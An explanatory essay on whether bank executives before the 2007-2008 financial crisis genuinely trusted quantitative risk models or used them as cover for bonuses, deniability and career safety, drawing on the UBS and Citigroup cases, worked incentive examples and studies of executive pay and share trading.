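# Genuine trust and strategic cover in executives' reliance on quantitative models

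## What is the difference between trusting a model and hiding behind it?

Banks and investment funds use quantitative risk models, which estimate future losses from records of past prices and defaults, to decide how much risk to take. When large banks lost tens of billions of dollars on American mortgages in 2007 and 2008, their leaders often said they had relied on models that turned out to be wrong. Economists and official investigators have argued ever since about whether those leaders had believed the models.

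Suppose an executive approves a large position in mortgage securities because the bank's model rates it as safe. The executive may simply think the model is right. But the approval will also raise this year's profit, and if the position loses money, few people will blame someone who followed the bank's own procedures. An observer can't tell from the approval alone whether the executive trusts the model or is using it as cover.

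The Swiss bank UBS made a decision of this kind on a very large scale. Its investment bank bundled mortgage securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are divided into slices, or tranches. The lowest tranches absorb losses first, and the "super-senior" tranche at the top loses money only after those below it are wiped out. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the regulator's public summary of its investigation, the super-senior tranches paid too little interest to attract outside investors, so the trading desk kept them. By the start of the crisis, it held about $50 billion. Because the tranches were rated AAA, the top credit rating, UBS treated them as adding nothing to its main measure of market risk, and they did not appear in the key internal risk reports. UBS later wrote off about $21.7 billion on them.

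The Swiss Commission leaned towards the innocent explanation. It found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken on incalculable risks "for the sole purpose of obtaining a higher bonus", or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. It also pointed out that the desk kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which would be odd if the desk expected a crash. But people paid on the current year's revenue might keep buying even if they did. UBS's own inquiry, as Swissinfo reported, criticised a bonus system that rewarded gross revenue with no formal check on whether the earnings would last. The Commission's finding also leaves open the possibility that bonuses were one motive among several. The Commission relied partly on the bank's own inquiry, and it conceded that supervisors had missed the danger too.

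### Trust, cover and the case in between

Executives genuinely trust a model when they rely on it because they believe its output is accurate enough to act on. They use it as strategic cover when they rely on it for what it lets them do or excuse, whether or not they believe it. The difference is that executives who trust a model give it up when they learn it is wrong, while those who use it as cover give it up when it stops being useful to them, for instance when its numbers begin to rule out a profitable trade. The same person can have both motives, so the practical question is often which one led to the decision.

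Cover can serve three motives:

- **Bonuses.** A low risk figure lets a profitable trade go ahead, and the profit feeds into pay. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness*, a chapter of the official US report on the crisis, investigators explain that Citigroup put the capital it needed against some super-senior tranches at effectively zero, because their prices hardly moved. Traders on its CDO desk earned bonus credit for the interest on securities that were waiting to go into new deals.
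- **Deniability.** This is being able to claim later that one did not know, or could not have known, of a risk. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive until November 2007, told the US inquiry that $40 billion of AAA-rated, "zero risk paper" would not have excited his attention, as HousingWire reported. Someone who sincerely thought the paper riskless would say that. The AAA label would be just as handy for someone who preferred not to hear more.
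- **Diffusion of responsibility.** This is the spreading of a decision over so many people and procedures that no one person answers for it. UBS approved its CDO deals one at a time and late in the process, and most of its business lines had no ceiling on the total, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission. Under such a procedure no one ever has to approve $50 billion as such. The regulator treated this as bad organisation and did not suggest that anyone had designed it to blur responsibility.

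All three motives arise because executives decide about other people's money. Economists call the party whose money or interests are at stake the principal, and the party who decides on its behalf the agent. The chief executive is the shareholders' agent, and the traders are the chief executive's agents. So "the bank trusted its model" can describe both a trader who used the model as cover and a chief executive who believed what the trader reported. The interests of principals and agents conflict most over tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Kashyap (2010), in *Lessons from the Financial Crisis for Risk Management*, compares taking on tail risk to selling insurance against rare events, where the premiums come in every year and look like the result of skill until the event happens.

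Motivated belief, a sincere belief held partly because it is pleasant or profitable, fits neither definition well. An executive could sincerely believe in a model, yet would have checked it much harder if its results had been unfavorable to the trade. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, mention wishful thinking and groupthink among the forces that may have distorted beliefs in finance before the crash. A shorter article by Cheng, Raina and Xiong adds that firms might even prefer over-optimistic staff, who cost less to motivate. If so, incentives could be responsible for a bank's losses even if everyone on its trading floor was sincere.

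### The two episodes and the models

Long-Term Capital Management was an American hedge fund, a private investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions. It used models to find small price gaps between similar securities and borrowed heavily to bet that the gaps would close. The fund collapsed in 1998. Kashyap notes that forced selling is central to accounts of the collapse, with one holder's sales pushing prices down and forcing the next holder to sell.

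Banks went through much the same spiral in 2007 and 2008. They had kept large amounts of mortgage securities and funded them with short-term loans that lenders stopped renewing. UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in all, and Citigroup wrote off $30 billion of the $43 billion it held in supposedly high-quality CDO tranches, according to The Independent's *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown*.

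Three kinds of model matter in these episodes. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99 percent level is expected to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, but the figure does not show how much more. The Gaussian copula was the standard pre-crisis model of how likely many borrowers were to default together. MacKenzie and Spears (2013) explain in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* that banks used this family of models to estimate the probability distribution of losses on a pool of loans or bonds. Credit ratings are grades that agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's give to a borrower or security according to how likely it is to pay, with AAA at the top.

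In practice banks stacked these models. At UBS the AAA rating shaped the VaR figure, which shaped the risk reports that senior managers used to make decisions. An error about the rating therefore affected every later step. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission identified one such error, which was treating a AAA-rated super-senior tranche like a AAA-rated government bond. The two differ because the tranches beneath the super-senior one can disappear quickly in a falling market.

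A chief executive may never have had an opinion about the model, and may instead have trusted people who trusted a model or used one. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's interview transcript *Charles Prince* (2010), Citigroup's former head said he did not know how far his staff had relied on credit ratings. He assumed they had not relied mainly on them, because his bond traders and chief risk manager had the best reputations on Wall Street.

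### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

"They believed the models" can mean that executives believed a model's calculations, believed house prices would not fall nationwide, or believed their own bank was safe. People held these beliefs in different combinations.

A model of mortgage losses estimates the losses for each path that house prices might take, but someone else has to judge which path is likely. Analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, in a report that Econlib quotes at second hand, estimated losses on subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) of 11.1 percent if house prices stayed flat and 17.1 percent if they fell by 5 percent a year. They named the second scenario "meltdown". Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making sense of the subprime crisis*, read analysts' reports from before the crash and found the same pattern more widely. Analysts understood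 that falling prices would be disastrous but thought a fall unlikely. Such an analyst could be roughly right to trust the model and still give terrible advice. But Gerardi and colleagues also found errors in the models themselves, since those built on individual loans would have predicted a smaller rise in foreclosures than occurred.

Citigroup's managers relied heavily on a belief about house prices. Prince recalled colleagues telling him that prices would have to fall 30 percent nationwide before the bank had problems, and that this had not happened since the Depression. Cheng and colleagues show that a house price index of 20 metropolitan areas fell by more than 30 percent between 2006 and 2011. But Citigroup was in serious trouble by the autumn of 2007, when most of that fall was still to come. Its managers had therefore misjudged both the housing market and how large a fall it would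 take to hurt the bank.

Bankers can doubt the market and still believe in their own bank. The managers of UBS's bond business saw signs that US housing was getting worse but remained convinced that their own strategies carried little risk. They held the top tranches, had hedges (offsetting trades meant to cover losses), and thought they could sell quickly. One kind of hedge covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses, yet the totals that senior managers saw excluded positions with that hedge. An e-mail in which a banker worries about subprime borrowers is therefore weak evidence that the banker disbelieved the bank's risk figures.

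### Why later testimony settles little

Prince gave his interview in March 2010, more than two years after he resigned, with lawyers present. He said he first heard of Citigroup's super-senior tranches in September 2007, and that Thomas Maheras, who ran the investment bank's trading side, insisted until leaving in October that the bank would never lose a penny on them. Asked whether he had inquired that summer which tranches the bank held, Prince called it an excellent question in hindsight and said it would not have occurred to anyone at the time. He also admitted that the conversations had "telescoped" in his memory, so he could not say when he learned the size of the position.

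All of this may be true. The difficulty is that an executive who had used the models as cover would say it too. Testimony changes the odds between two explanations only as far as it is likelier under one than under the other:

odds of trust against cover, after the testimony = odds before × (chance of this testimony under trust ÷ chance of this testimony under cover)

Nearly every executive in Prince's position would say "we thought it was safe", so the fraction is close to one and the odds hardly change. The same is true of the claim by Robert Rubin, a former chairman of the executive committee of Citigroup's board, that almost no financial models had included so large a fall in housing. That claim can be accurate and still be an excuse. HousingWire reported that Bill Thomas, the vice chair of the US inquiry, expressed some disbelief that the bank had not known of the danger.

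The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission did not clearly take either side. In the conclusions of its report, it warned that people with a stake in the status quo might be tempted to claim that no one could have foreseen the crisis. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that the firms which kept the top tranches "had believed their own models". The two statements are compatible because outsiders can foresee a risk that the people who profit from it sincerely deny.

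### Tests that do not depend on hindsight

Better evidence comes from what people did and said before they knew the outcome.

| Test | Genuine trust predicts | Strategic cover predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Where did they put their own money? | They hold or buy what the model shows to be safe | They sell or stay out while the bank buys |
| What did they say before the crisis? | Private messages match public assurances | Private doubts sit beside public assurances |
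| Did they obey the model when it told them to stop? | They cut the position | They raise the limit, waive it or change the model |
| Did they avoid information? | They look for data that could prove the model wrong | They leave awkward questions unasked |

The money test is appealing because it excludes job incentives. Cheng and colleagues studied the homes that finance staff bought for themselves, reasoning that these purchases exposed the buyers to house prices without earning them a bonus. But this test cannot distinguish plain trust from motivated belief, because people who have talked themselves into a belief will invest in it as readily as anyone else.

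The audience for a statement made before the crisis affects how well it shows what an executive believed. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit of the insurer AIG that guaranteed CDOs against default, told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on those deals. But an executive has every reason to reassure investors on an earnings call. An internal message is better evidence of what its writer believed, and Andrew Forster, who worked in Cassano's unit, had earlier written to colleagues that they were taking on "a huge amount of sub prime mortgage exposure".

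In July 2007 Prince made his best-known remark, that Citigroup was "still dancing". He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had meant loans to private-equity firms, and Kashyap reads the remark the same way. It is quite damaging as evidence about those loans, because Prince thought their terms were poor and believed that no bank could stop making them on its own. But it isn't evidence about mortgage models, even though it is often taken as proof that he saw the mortgage crash coming.

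Executives who ignore a warning may still trust their models. UBS's CDO and mortgage teams were asking for higher risk limits in 2007 while the bank's own analysts warned about subprime, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. This could be a sign of cover, but it also fits sincere trust, because a desk that really believes its holdings are riskless will find any limit too tight. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that even those analysts had not expected AAA securities to suffer. Merrill Lynch ignored the objections of a senior risk manager, John Breit, and lowered his status, according to a newspaper account that Kashyap quotes. This shows what the firm thought of Breit's warnings, but not what it thought of its models. The test works best when the model's own output counts against a trade that its users want.

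Avoiding information is the sign that best distinguishes motivated belief from plain trust, but it is also the hardest to prove, because busy people fail to ask questions for ordinary reasons. UBS's internal auditors told a group risk committee that top-rated tranches could lose their protection suddenly, and the regulator found no evidence that anyone followed up on that point. But after the same meeting, the committee ordered a thorough search of the investment bank's positions for similar risks, and the results arrived only after the crisis had begun.

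## Why would executives rely on a model they did not believe?

An executive who doubts a risk model could have it corrected or refuse trades based on it. But the executive may do better by keeping quiet if the model's low estimate of risk brings in a bonus now and other people bear most of the loss later. Reputation can have the same effect, because an executive who fails using the same model as every other bank will get less blame than one who fails alone.

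### Pay and hidden tail risk

Two years before the crisis began, Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, explained how modern pay encourages people to take tail risks and hide them. Rajan, then head of research at the International Monetary Fund, described the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s as extremely cautious. Their salaries were largely fixed, so they gained little when a risky loan paid off, and obvious incompetence could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Today's investment managers earn more when their returns are high and, usually, when their funds grow. Savers rush into funds that beat the market but are slow to leave funds that lag behind it, so a good year raises a manager's income much more than a bad year lowers it.

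Investors also compare managers with one another. A manager with no special skill can still come out ahead by taking a risk that the comparison doesn't account for, because extra risk usually earns extra return. Tail risk works well for this because the losses are rare. A fund that guarantees other companies' debts can look skillful for years before anyone finds out whether its premiums were high enough, and the manager collects a bonus long before then.

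Rajan gave examples from the 1990s. Several American money market funds, which savers treated as riskless, came close to losing their investors' money in 1994 because they had used risky derivatives to raise their returns. Hedge funds that bet on price gaps between similar bonds, as Long-Term Capital Management did, lost an average of 2.58 percent in their worst month between 1990 and 1997. They then lost more than 6 percent in September 1998 and again in October.

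Rajan presented the argument as his personal view in a speech to central bankers, *The Greenspan Era* (2005). In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2005), a participant objected that old-fashioned banks had paid people to grow their loan books, and said "I can't think of a worse incentive". If that is right, Rajan judged past bankers too favorably, but his point about tail risk doesn't depend on them.

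A bigger difficulty is that Rajan was writing mainly about investment funds. He thought bank managers' pay followed returns less closely, and he expected banks to keep the riskiest slices of the loans they packaged, whereas UBS got into trouble by keeping the slices that looked safest. He came closer to the UBS case in a footnote, where he wrote that much of the exposure of insurers and pension funds came from senior tranches. He also allowed that managers who sold such insurance might sincerely believe they had hedged it.

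More recent data support part of the argument. Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2025), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, studied mutual funds whose fees depend on beating a benchmark. Funds with stronger short-term rewards tended to depart further from the benchmark, and the prospect of future fees weakened this effect. But the effects on performance were modest, and mutual funds may offer less room for hidden bets than a bank's trading desk.

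### A worked example

Suppose a bank's trading desk insures $10 billion of securities for a premium of $20 million a year. The true chance of a disaster is 2 percent a year, and a disaster would cost the bank $3 billion. The bank's average loss from disasters is therefore $60 million a year, or $40 million after subtracting the premium.

But the bank's model puts the chance of disaster at 0.05 percent. On that figure disasters cost only $1.5 million a year, so the desk reports a profit of $18.5 million. The head of the desk gets 10 percent of this, or $1.85 million. If a disaster happens, the bank closes the desk and pays no bonus for that year, but the trader keeps the earlier bonuses. The chance of getting through the first year without a disaster is 0.98, the chance of getting through two years is 0.98², and so on. Over five years the trader's expected bonus, in millions of dollars, is

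1.85 × (0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + 0.98⁴ + 0.98⁵) ≈ 8.7

Over the same five years the bank can expect to lose about $192 million, even before it pays the bonuses. Now compare a trader who believes the model with a cynic who knows the true figure:

| | Believer | Cynic |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disaster, in the trader's own view | 0.05% | 2% |
| Average yearly result for the bank, in the trader's own view | $18.5m gain | $40m loss |
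| Trader's expected bonus over five years | $9.2m | $8.7m |
| Decision | Take the trade | Take the trade |

The cynic expects a slightly smaller bonus, but it is still far better than nothing. The cynic would take the trade unless disaster were certain, because the bonus can never fall below zero.

The cynic still needs the model, because the trade looks profitable only if the estimated probability of the $3 billion loss is below about 0.67 percent (the $20 million premium divided by the loss). If the bank used the true probability, the desk would report a loss and nobody would approve the trade. So a cynic has a reason to defend the model's estimate in meetings as firmly as a believer would.

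As long as the model supports the trade, an observer can't tell the believer from the cynic by how they act at work, because both would ask for higher limits and point to the same risk report. If new data raised the model's estimate to 1 percent, the believer would want to close the position and the cynic would want a different model, because the desk would then report an expected loss of $10 million a year.

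A large enough personal loss would also make the two traders act differently. If neither minds risk for its own sake, the cynic will refuse the trade if a disaster would cost them more than 49 times the yearly bonus (0.98 ÷ 0.02), or about $91 million. The believer will keep trading until the loss reaches about 2,000 times the bonus. Few traders have $91 million to lose, but a chief executive with a large shareholding may have a great deal at stake. This is why economists have looked closely at executives' own investments.

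The example leaves out some things that would discourage a cynic, such as the risk of a damaged career or a dislike of gambling. It also leaves out day-one profit, the practice of booking a multi-year trade's expected profit all at once, which would bring the bonus forward and make the trade more tempting.

### Why don't investors and lenders stop it?

Shareholders and investors can't tell from past returns whether they are paying for luck. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proved this for hedge funds, which often keep their trades secret, by showing how a manager with no skill can copy the results of a brilliant one.

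Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund wants to beat a safe investment by 10 percent this year. The manager sells options that pay out a fixed sum, $110 million in total, if the market falls below a certain level. Buyers pay about 9 cents for each dollar of potential payout, so the sale brings in $10 million, and the fund now holds just enough to cover the full $110 million. If the market stays above that level, the options expire and the fund has its 10 percent. If the market falls below it, the fund loses everything. At a fair price, the chance of this loss is about 9 percent.

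A manager who repeats this every year has a 38.6 percent chance of beating the safe investment by 10 percent in each of ten years. A common hedge fund contract pays the manager 2 percent of the fund and 20 percent of any excess profit. Foster and Young calculated that, under this contract, an unskilled manager who adds no value can expect to earn more than $40 million over the ten years if safe investments return 5 percent. A manager with real skill and the same record would earn about twice as much. Rajan later called such returns "fake alpha" (alpha is the part of a return that comes from skill), as quoted in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*.

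The obvious reforms don't solve the problem. Foster and Young considered paying the 20 percent bonus only at the end of the ten years. An unskilled manager would then be likely to get nothing, but if the fund survived, it would have grown so much that the expected bonus is still $43.3 million, or about $26 million in today's money. Making managers invest in their own funds doesn't change how much the unskilled earn relative to the skilled. Fines would deter the unskilled, but all managers would have to set money aside to cover them, and a skilled manager could earn more by investing that money privately. Foster and Young showed that any fine large enough to keep out unskilled managers who don't mind risk would keep out the skilled ones too.

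They added that it makes little difference to investors whether such a manager is a con artist or an honest person who has mistaken good luck for skill, because the returns look the same until the fund collapses. In the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) concluded that delayed bonuses and clawbacks, which take back bonuses after later losses, won't end the gaming unless investors can also see what the managers hold and how they trade.

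A bank's directors are better placed than a hedge fund's investors because they can ask to see the positions. But to judge a position they need a probability of disaster, and they usually get it from the model the desk already uses. Experience corrects that model very slowly. In the worked example, the desk has a 90 percent chance of getting through five years without a disaster even though the model is badly wrong. It would take about 150 years without a disaster for the record to favor the model's figure of 0.05 percent over the true figure by 20 to 1. A board that cites five good years as proof of the model therefore has almost no evidence for it.

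Shareholders may also not want to stop the trade. If a company fails, its shareholders lose only what they invested, and its creditors bear the remaining losses. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú explain in *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis* that this gives shareholders an incentive to gamble, which grows stronger the more the company has borrowed. Large banks borrow far more than most companies do.

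Suppose the bank in the worked example has only $500 million of shareholders' money. The shareholders keep the $20 million premium in 98 years out of 100 and lose their $500 million in the other two, so they gain $9.6 million a year on average, even though the trade loses money for the bank as a whole. The creditors lose $49.6 million a year on average, unless a government rescues them.

An executive in this position could serve the shareholders faithfully and still use the model as cover, because it is the bank's lenders and supervisors who need the reassurance of a low estimate of risk. Better control by shareholders wouldn't help, and might make things worse. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (Van Bekkum, 2013) cites research by Beltratti and Stulz, who found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis than other banks.

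### Why is it safer to fail with everyone else?

Executives also care about their reputations, which can lead them to use a model they doubt even when no bonus depends on it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled managers who copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know.

In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and employers judge from the results which managers are able. Able managers receive real information about the investment, while the others receive noise. Because able managers observe the same facts, they tend to reach the same conclusion, so employers treat agreement as a sign of ability. If both managers invest and lose money, employers may blame bad luck, but a second manager who goes against the first and is wrong looks incompetent. The second manager may therefore follow the first even when their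 own information favors the opposite choice.

Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers' copying of one another doesn't require able managers to receive similar information, except in special cases. Scharfstein and Stein had believed they needed that assumption.

A bank's failure does less damage to its chief executive's reputation if rival banks fail too. Suppose a board thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its chief executive is competent. A competent executive has a 1 percent chance of ruining the bank while its rivals prosper, and an incompetent one has a 5 percent chance. If the bank fails alone, the board should lower its estimate that the executive is competent to about 17 percent. But if a crash ruins every bank, however well managed, the board learns nothing about the executive's competence and its estimate stays at 50 percent.

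A standard risk model makes this protection easier to get. Banks that use the same model tend to find the same trades attractive, so they often lose money together, and afterwards each can show that it followed normal practice. An executive who rejects the model gives up both advantages and looks foolish every year that the danger fails to appear. Rajan made a similar point about fund managers who suspect that popular shares are overpriced. They buy the shares anyway because investors will excuse a loss that everyone else suffered, and after a crash the managers can blame the market and find a job at another fund.

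Rajan expected young, unproven managers to take more hidden tail risk and established ones to follow the crowd more. The two habits reinforce each other during a boom. When managers follow the crowd, their buying pushes prices too high, which makes a sudden crash more likely, and they worry less about the crash because their rivals would suffer it too.

John Maynard Keynes described this kind of banker in August 1931, a month after a banking crisis in Germany. *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931) says that a "sound" banker is not one who foresees danger and avoids it, but one who is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him. Keynes was describing which bankers get blamed, and a banker ruined along with his fellows would escape blame whether or not he had foreseen the danger. A blog post from the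 crisis, *Keynes on Why Bankers Didn’t Avoid Danger* (2008), therefore reads too much into the line when it uses it to explain why bankers who "almost all knew" that a collapse was coming did nothing.

Shareholders' expectations can have a similar effect. Brandenburger and Polak showed that managers who care about today's share price may make the choice the market favors, even when they have better information. This can happen at many firms at once, and it wastes more information than ordinary copying. In a boom, a bank's chief executive might therefore stay in mortgages only because investors would punish the bank for leaving.

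An executive who gives a model an even chance of being right could still use it out of concern for their career, because using it is the safest choice for them whether or not it is right. Career concerns are therefore a more believable motive than outright cynicism for top bank executives, who rarely knew enough about a model to be sure it was false. Charles Prince's view that no bank could stop making poor private-equity loans on its own sounds like a career concern, although he was talking about competition, not his reputation.

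Executives may also copy other banks for an innocent reason: those banks may know something they don't. If twenty well-staffed banks use a model, that is some evidence that it works, and a sensible newcomer might adopt it for that reason alone. But the twenty may have copied one another, which would weaken the evidence. An executive who copied the model to learn from other banks would drop it after finding strong evidence against it, while one who copied it for safety would keep using it.

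### Did banks that rewarded risk take more of it?

All of this shows that using models as cover would have benefited executives, but not that this was anyone's motive, since people often have other reasons for doing what benefits them. Economists can't observe motives across hundreds of banks, but they can check whether banks whose pay rewarded risk took more of it. If they didn't, it would be hard to argue that bonuses explain how banks used their models.

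Most studies measure a chief executive's incentives using delta and vega. Delta is how much the executive's shares and options gain in value when the share price rises by 1 percent. Vega is how much the options gain in value when the share price becomes slightly more volatile. Options gain value from volatility because their owner profits from a large rise but can let them lapse after a large fall.

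The best-known result comes from Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who compared chief executives' share and option incentives before the crisis with their banks' results during it and found no significant link between vega and performance. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú suspected that vega was the wrong measure. If shareholders in a heavily indebted bank gain from risk, a chief executive who owns a lot of ordinary shares will gain from it too, with or without options.

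Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú tested this on 129 large American financial firms, comparing each chief executive's incentives in 2006 with whether the firm failed between 2007 and 2010. They counted rescues as failures, so the list included Bear Stearns, which JPMorgan agreed to buy with the Federal Reserve's help. Among firms with a lot of debt, a higher delta went with a significantly higher chance of failure. Among firms with less debt it didn't, and vega made no significant difference. The pattern was weaker in the years before and after the crisis, which they put down to ordinary risk measures missing tail risk in calm times.

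Chesney, Stromberg and Wagner (2017), in *Managerial incentives to take asset risk*, came to a similar conclusion by measuring incentives differently. The usual measure is how much an executive gains when the bank's shares become riskier. Chesney and colleagues calculated how much the executive gains when the bank's assets, such as loans and securities, become riskier, which depends on how much the bank has borrowed. By this measure, banks whose executives had stronger incentives in 2003–2006 mostly had larger write-downs in 2007 and 2008. They had also put more money into mortgage securities and low-quality real estate. The usual measure explained very little.

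The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.40, so whether a study finds an effect can depend on which measure it uses. The idea that debt gives shareholders a reason to gamble dates from the 1970s, so nobody invented it to explain a failed result. That counts against the suspicion that researchers kept trying measures until one worked.

Some executives are also creditors of their bank, because it owes them pensions and deferred pay that it has not set money aside for. Economists call this inside debt. If the bank goes bankrupt, these executives must claim what they are owed alongside its other unsecured creditors, so they have a reason to be careful. Van Bekkum studied 319 American banks whose chief executive or finance chief held inside debt at the end of 2006. Banks where it made up more of the executives' stake had smaller stock market losses between July 2007 and March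 2009, and a lower risk of extreme losses. Banks with little inside debt had gained more value before the crisis, as one would expect if they had been paid for taking on the risk of rare, large losses.

About 17 percent of these banks were taken over or left the stock exchange, which could have distorted the result, so Van Bekkum used their final prices to allow for it. He also corrected statistically for the possibility that cautious banks choose cautious pay. Such corrections reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because no bank set its executives' pay at random.

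Other studies found mixed results. According to Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú, Gande and Kalpathy found that banks with a higher vega before the crisis needed more emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, which is hard to reconcile with the studies that found no effect of vega. Chesney and colleagues report that DeYoung, Peng and Yan found that banks with high delta or high vega held more mortgage securities. This is puzzling because economists had expected delta and vega to have opposite effects. An executive with a lot of wealth in the bank's shares has more to lose from a gamble, and in a bank with moderate debt, the fear of that loss may outweigh the temptation to gamble.

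Higher risk may also lead to higher pay. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (discussed by Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú and by Chesney and colleagues) found that riskier financial firms paid more, and suggested that the firms set pay to suit the risk they already carried. Pay and losses would then rise together even if no executive had taken a risk to earn a bonus.

If pay did affect risk, that would count against the simplest innocent explanation, that every bank trusted much the same models and all of them were wrong together. A shared mistake doesn't explain why banks with certain kinds of pay lost more. But an effect of pay on risk would not count against motivated belief, because pay could encourage executives to believe a convenient model as easily as it could encourage them to use one they doubted.

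## What do executives' own investments show about their beliefs?

Banks pay their senior executives partly in the bank's own shares, so a disaster that a risk model misses will cost the executives money. An executive who knows about the danger should sell shares before it happens, while one who trusts the model has no special reason to. Researchers can check who sold, because US law requires senior managers and directors to report trades in their own company's shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

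The test works much better for some beliefs than for others. Suppose a chief executive expects the bank's shares to return 10 percent in a normal year, but thinks there is a 2 percent chance each year that a disaster will make them worthless. The expected return is then

0.98 × 1.10 − 1 = 7.8 percent

Executives who keep shares in their own firm may still doubt its risk model. Suppose the shares return 10 percent in a normal year and become worthless in a disaster. An executive who believed a model that put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.05 percent would expect a return of 9.9 percent. One who thought the chance was 2 percent, forty times the model's estimate, would still expect 7.8 percent. Both have good reason to keep their shares, which lose money on average only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 9 percent a year. So an executive who held on probably didn't expect a collapse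 soon, but may still have thought the model's estimate was far too low.

Sales are ambiguous too, because executives sell to pay taxes or diversify their savings. In November 2006, one of Citigroup's independent directors sold about $738 million of the bank's shares. The reported reason was estate tax planning (Cziraki, 2011, *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis*), so the sale, though well timed, is poor evidence that the director doubted Citigroup's mortgage holdings.

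Some cynics may also have kept their shares out of caution. Insiders who sell while they know of undisclosed bad news risk prosecution, and investors may take a large sale as a warning.

### Did bank chief executives sell?

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined the chief executives of 95 large American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth $35.6 million, and the median holding was 8.1 times that year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held $1.06 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $912 million.

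The executives could have sold most of this wealth. Companies that set a minimum holding typically ask a chief executive to keep shares worth three to five times their salary, but the median bank chief executive held shares worth more than 25 times theirs. Many also kept options they could have exercised at a profit.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz then followed the trades through 2007 and 2008. On average, chief executives sold around 2 percent of their original shares each quarter. That adds up to a fair amount over two years, but new grants roughly replaced the shares they sold, and more than three-quarters of the executives reported no sales. The exception was the quarter in which Lehman went bankrupt, when those who traded sold almost 10 percent, but most of the damage had happened by then.

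An executive can also remove the risk without selling, by buying derivatives that pay out if the share price falls. The SEC has required insiders to report such hedges since 1996. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for several common kinds and found none. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares by the end of 2008, and the median lost $5.1 million.

These losses are hard to reconcile with the idea that most bank chief executives knew a crash was near. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also compared the size of each chief executive's stake with the bank's performance. They measured the stake by how many dollars the executive gained when the share price rose by 1 percent. A stake one standard deviation larger, which here means four to five times as large, was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The result held when they left out the investment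 banks.

The chief executives of the worst banks had more of their own money at stake than those of other banks. If they had been cynics, one would expect them to have had little at stake, because the prospect of a large enough personal loss would deter even a cynic from a trade. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that these chief executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders and for themselves.

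But the finding depends on measuring stakes in dollars. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz used the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned, they found no significant link with share returns. Shareholders in a heavily indebted bank can gain from risky bets, so a chief executive with a big holding might have understood the risk and thought it worth taking.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's evidence on cash bonuses weakens the claim that chief executives wrecked their banks for a bonus. Banks that paid their chief executives large cash bonuses relative to salary did worse, but the link disappeared once Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for the bank's size and how highly investors valued it. They had no data on traders, whose bonuses may have mattered more.

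### How much had executives already taken out?

People who blamed the crisis on honest mistakes often pointed to Bear Stearns and Lehman. Cayne's shares in Bear Stearns were worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007, and he got $61 million for them when the bank collapsed in March 2008. Fuld lost about $931 million on his Lehman shares, measured from their peak.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that these losses leave out money the executives had already taken home. They added up what the top five executives at each bank received from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and compared it with what the same people owned at the start. The figures below are in millions of 2009 dollars.

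| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Share sales, minus the cost of shares bought | 1,106 | 850 |
| Shares left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total taken out or left | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Holdings at the start | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, while nine of these ten executives made a net gain. Neither bank took back any bonuses. The estimate for Lehman may be too low, because three of its five executives first disclosed their holdings after 2000, so Bebchuk and colleagues had to use those later and probably larger holdings as the starting figure.

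They concluded that the executives had an incentive to raise short-term profits even if this made a crash more likely at some uncertain date. But they conceded that the executives couldn't have foreseen the collapse, because executives who had would have sold the shares they still held in 2007. They also accepted that this incentive may not have affected anyone's decisions, since an executive who saw no danger would have acted the same way without it.

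The yearly sales don't suggest that the executives shared a plan to exit. Cayne sold the most in 2003, when he made $67 million. He made only $12 million in 2006 and $15 million in 2007. He sold about 2.7 million shares between 2000 and 2007 and still had 5.7 million when the bank collapsed.

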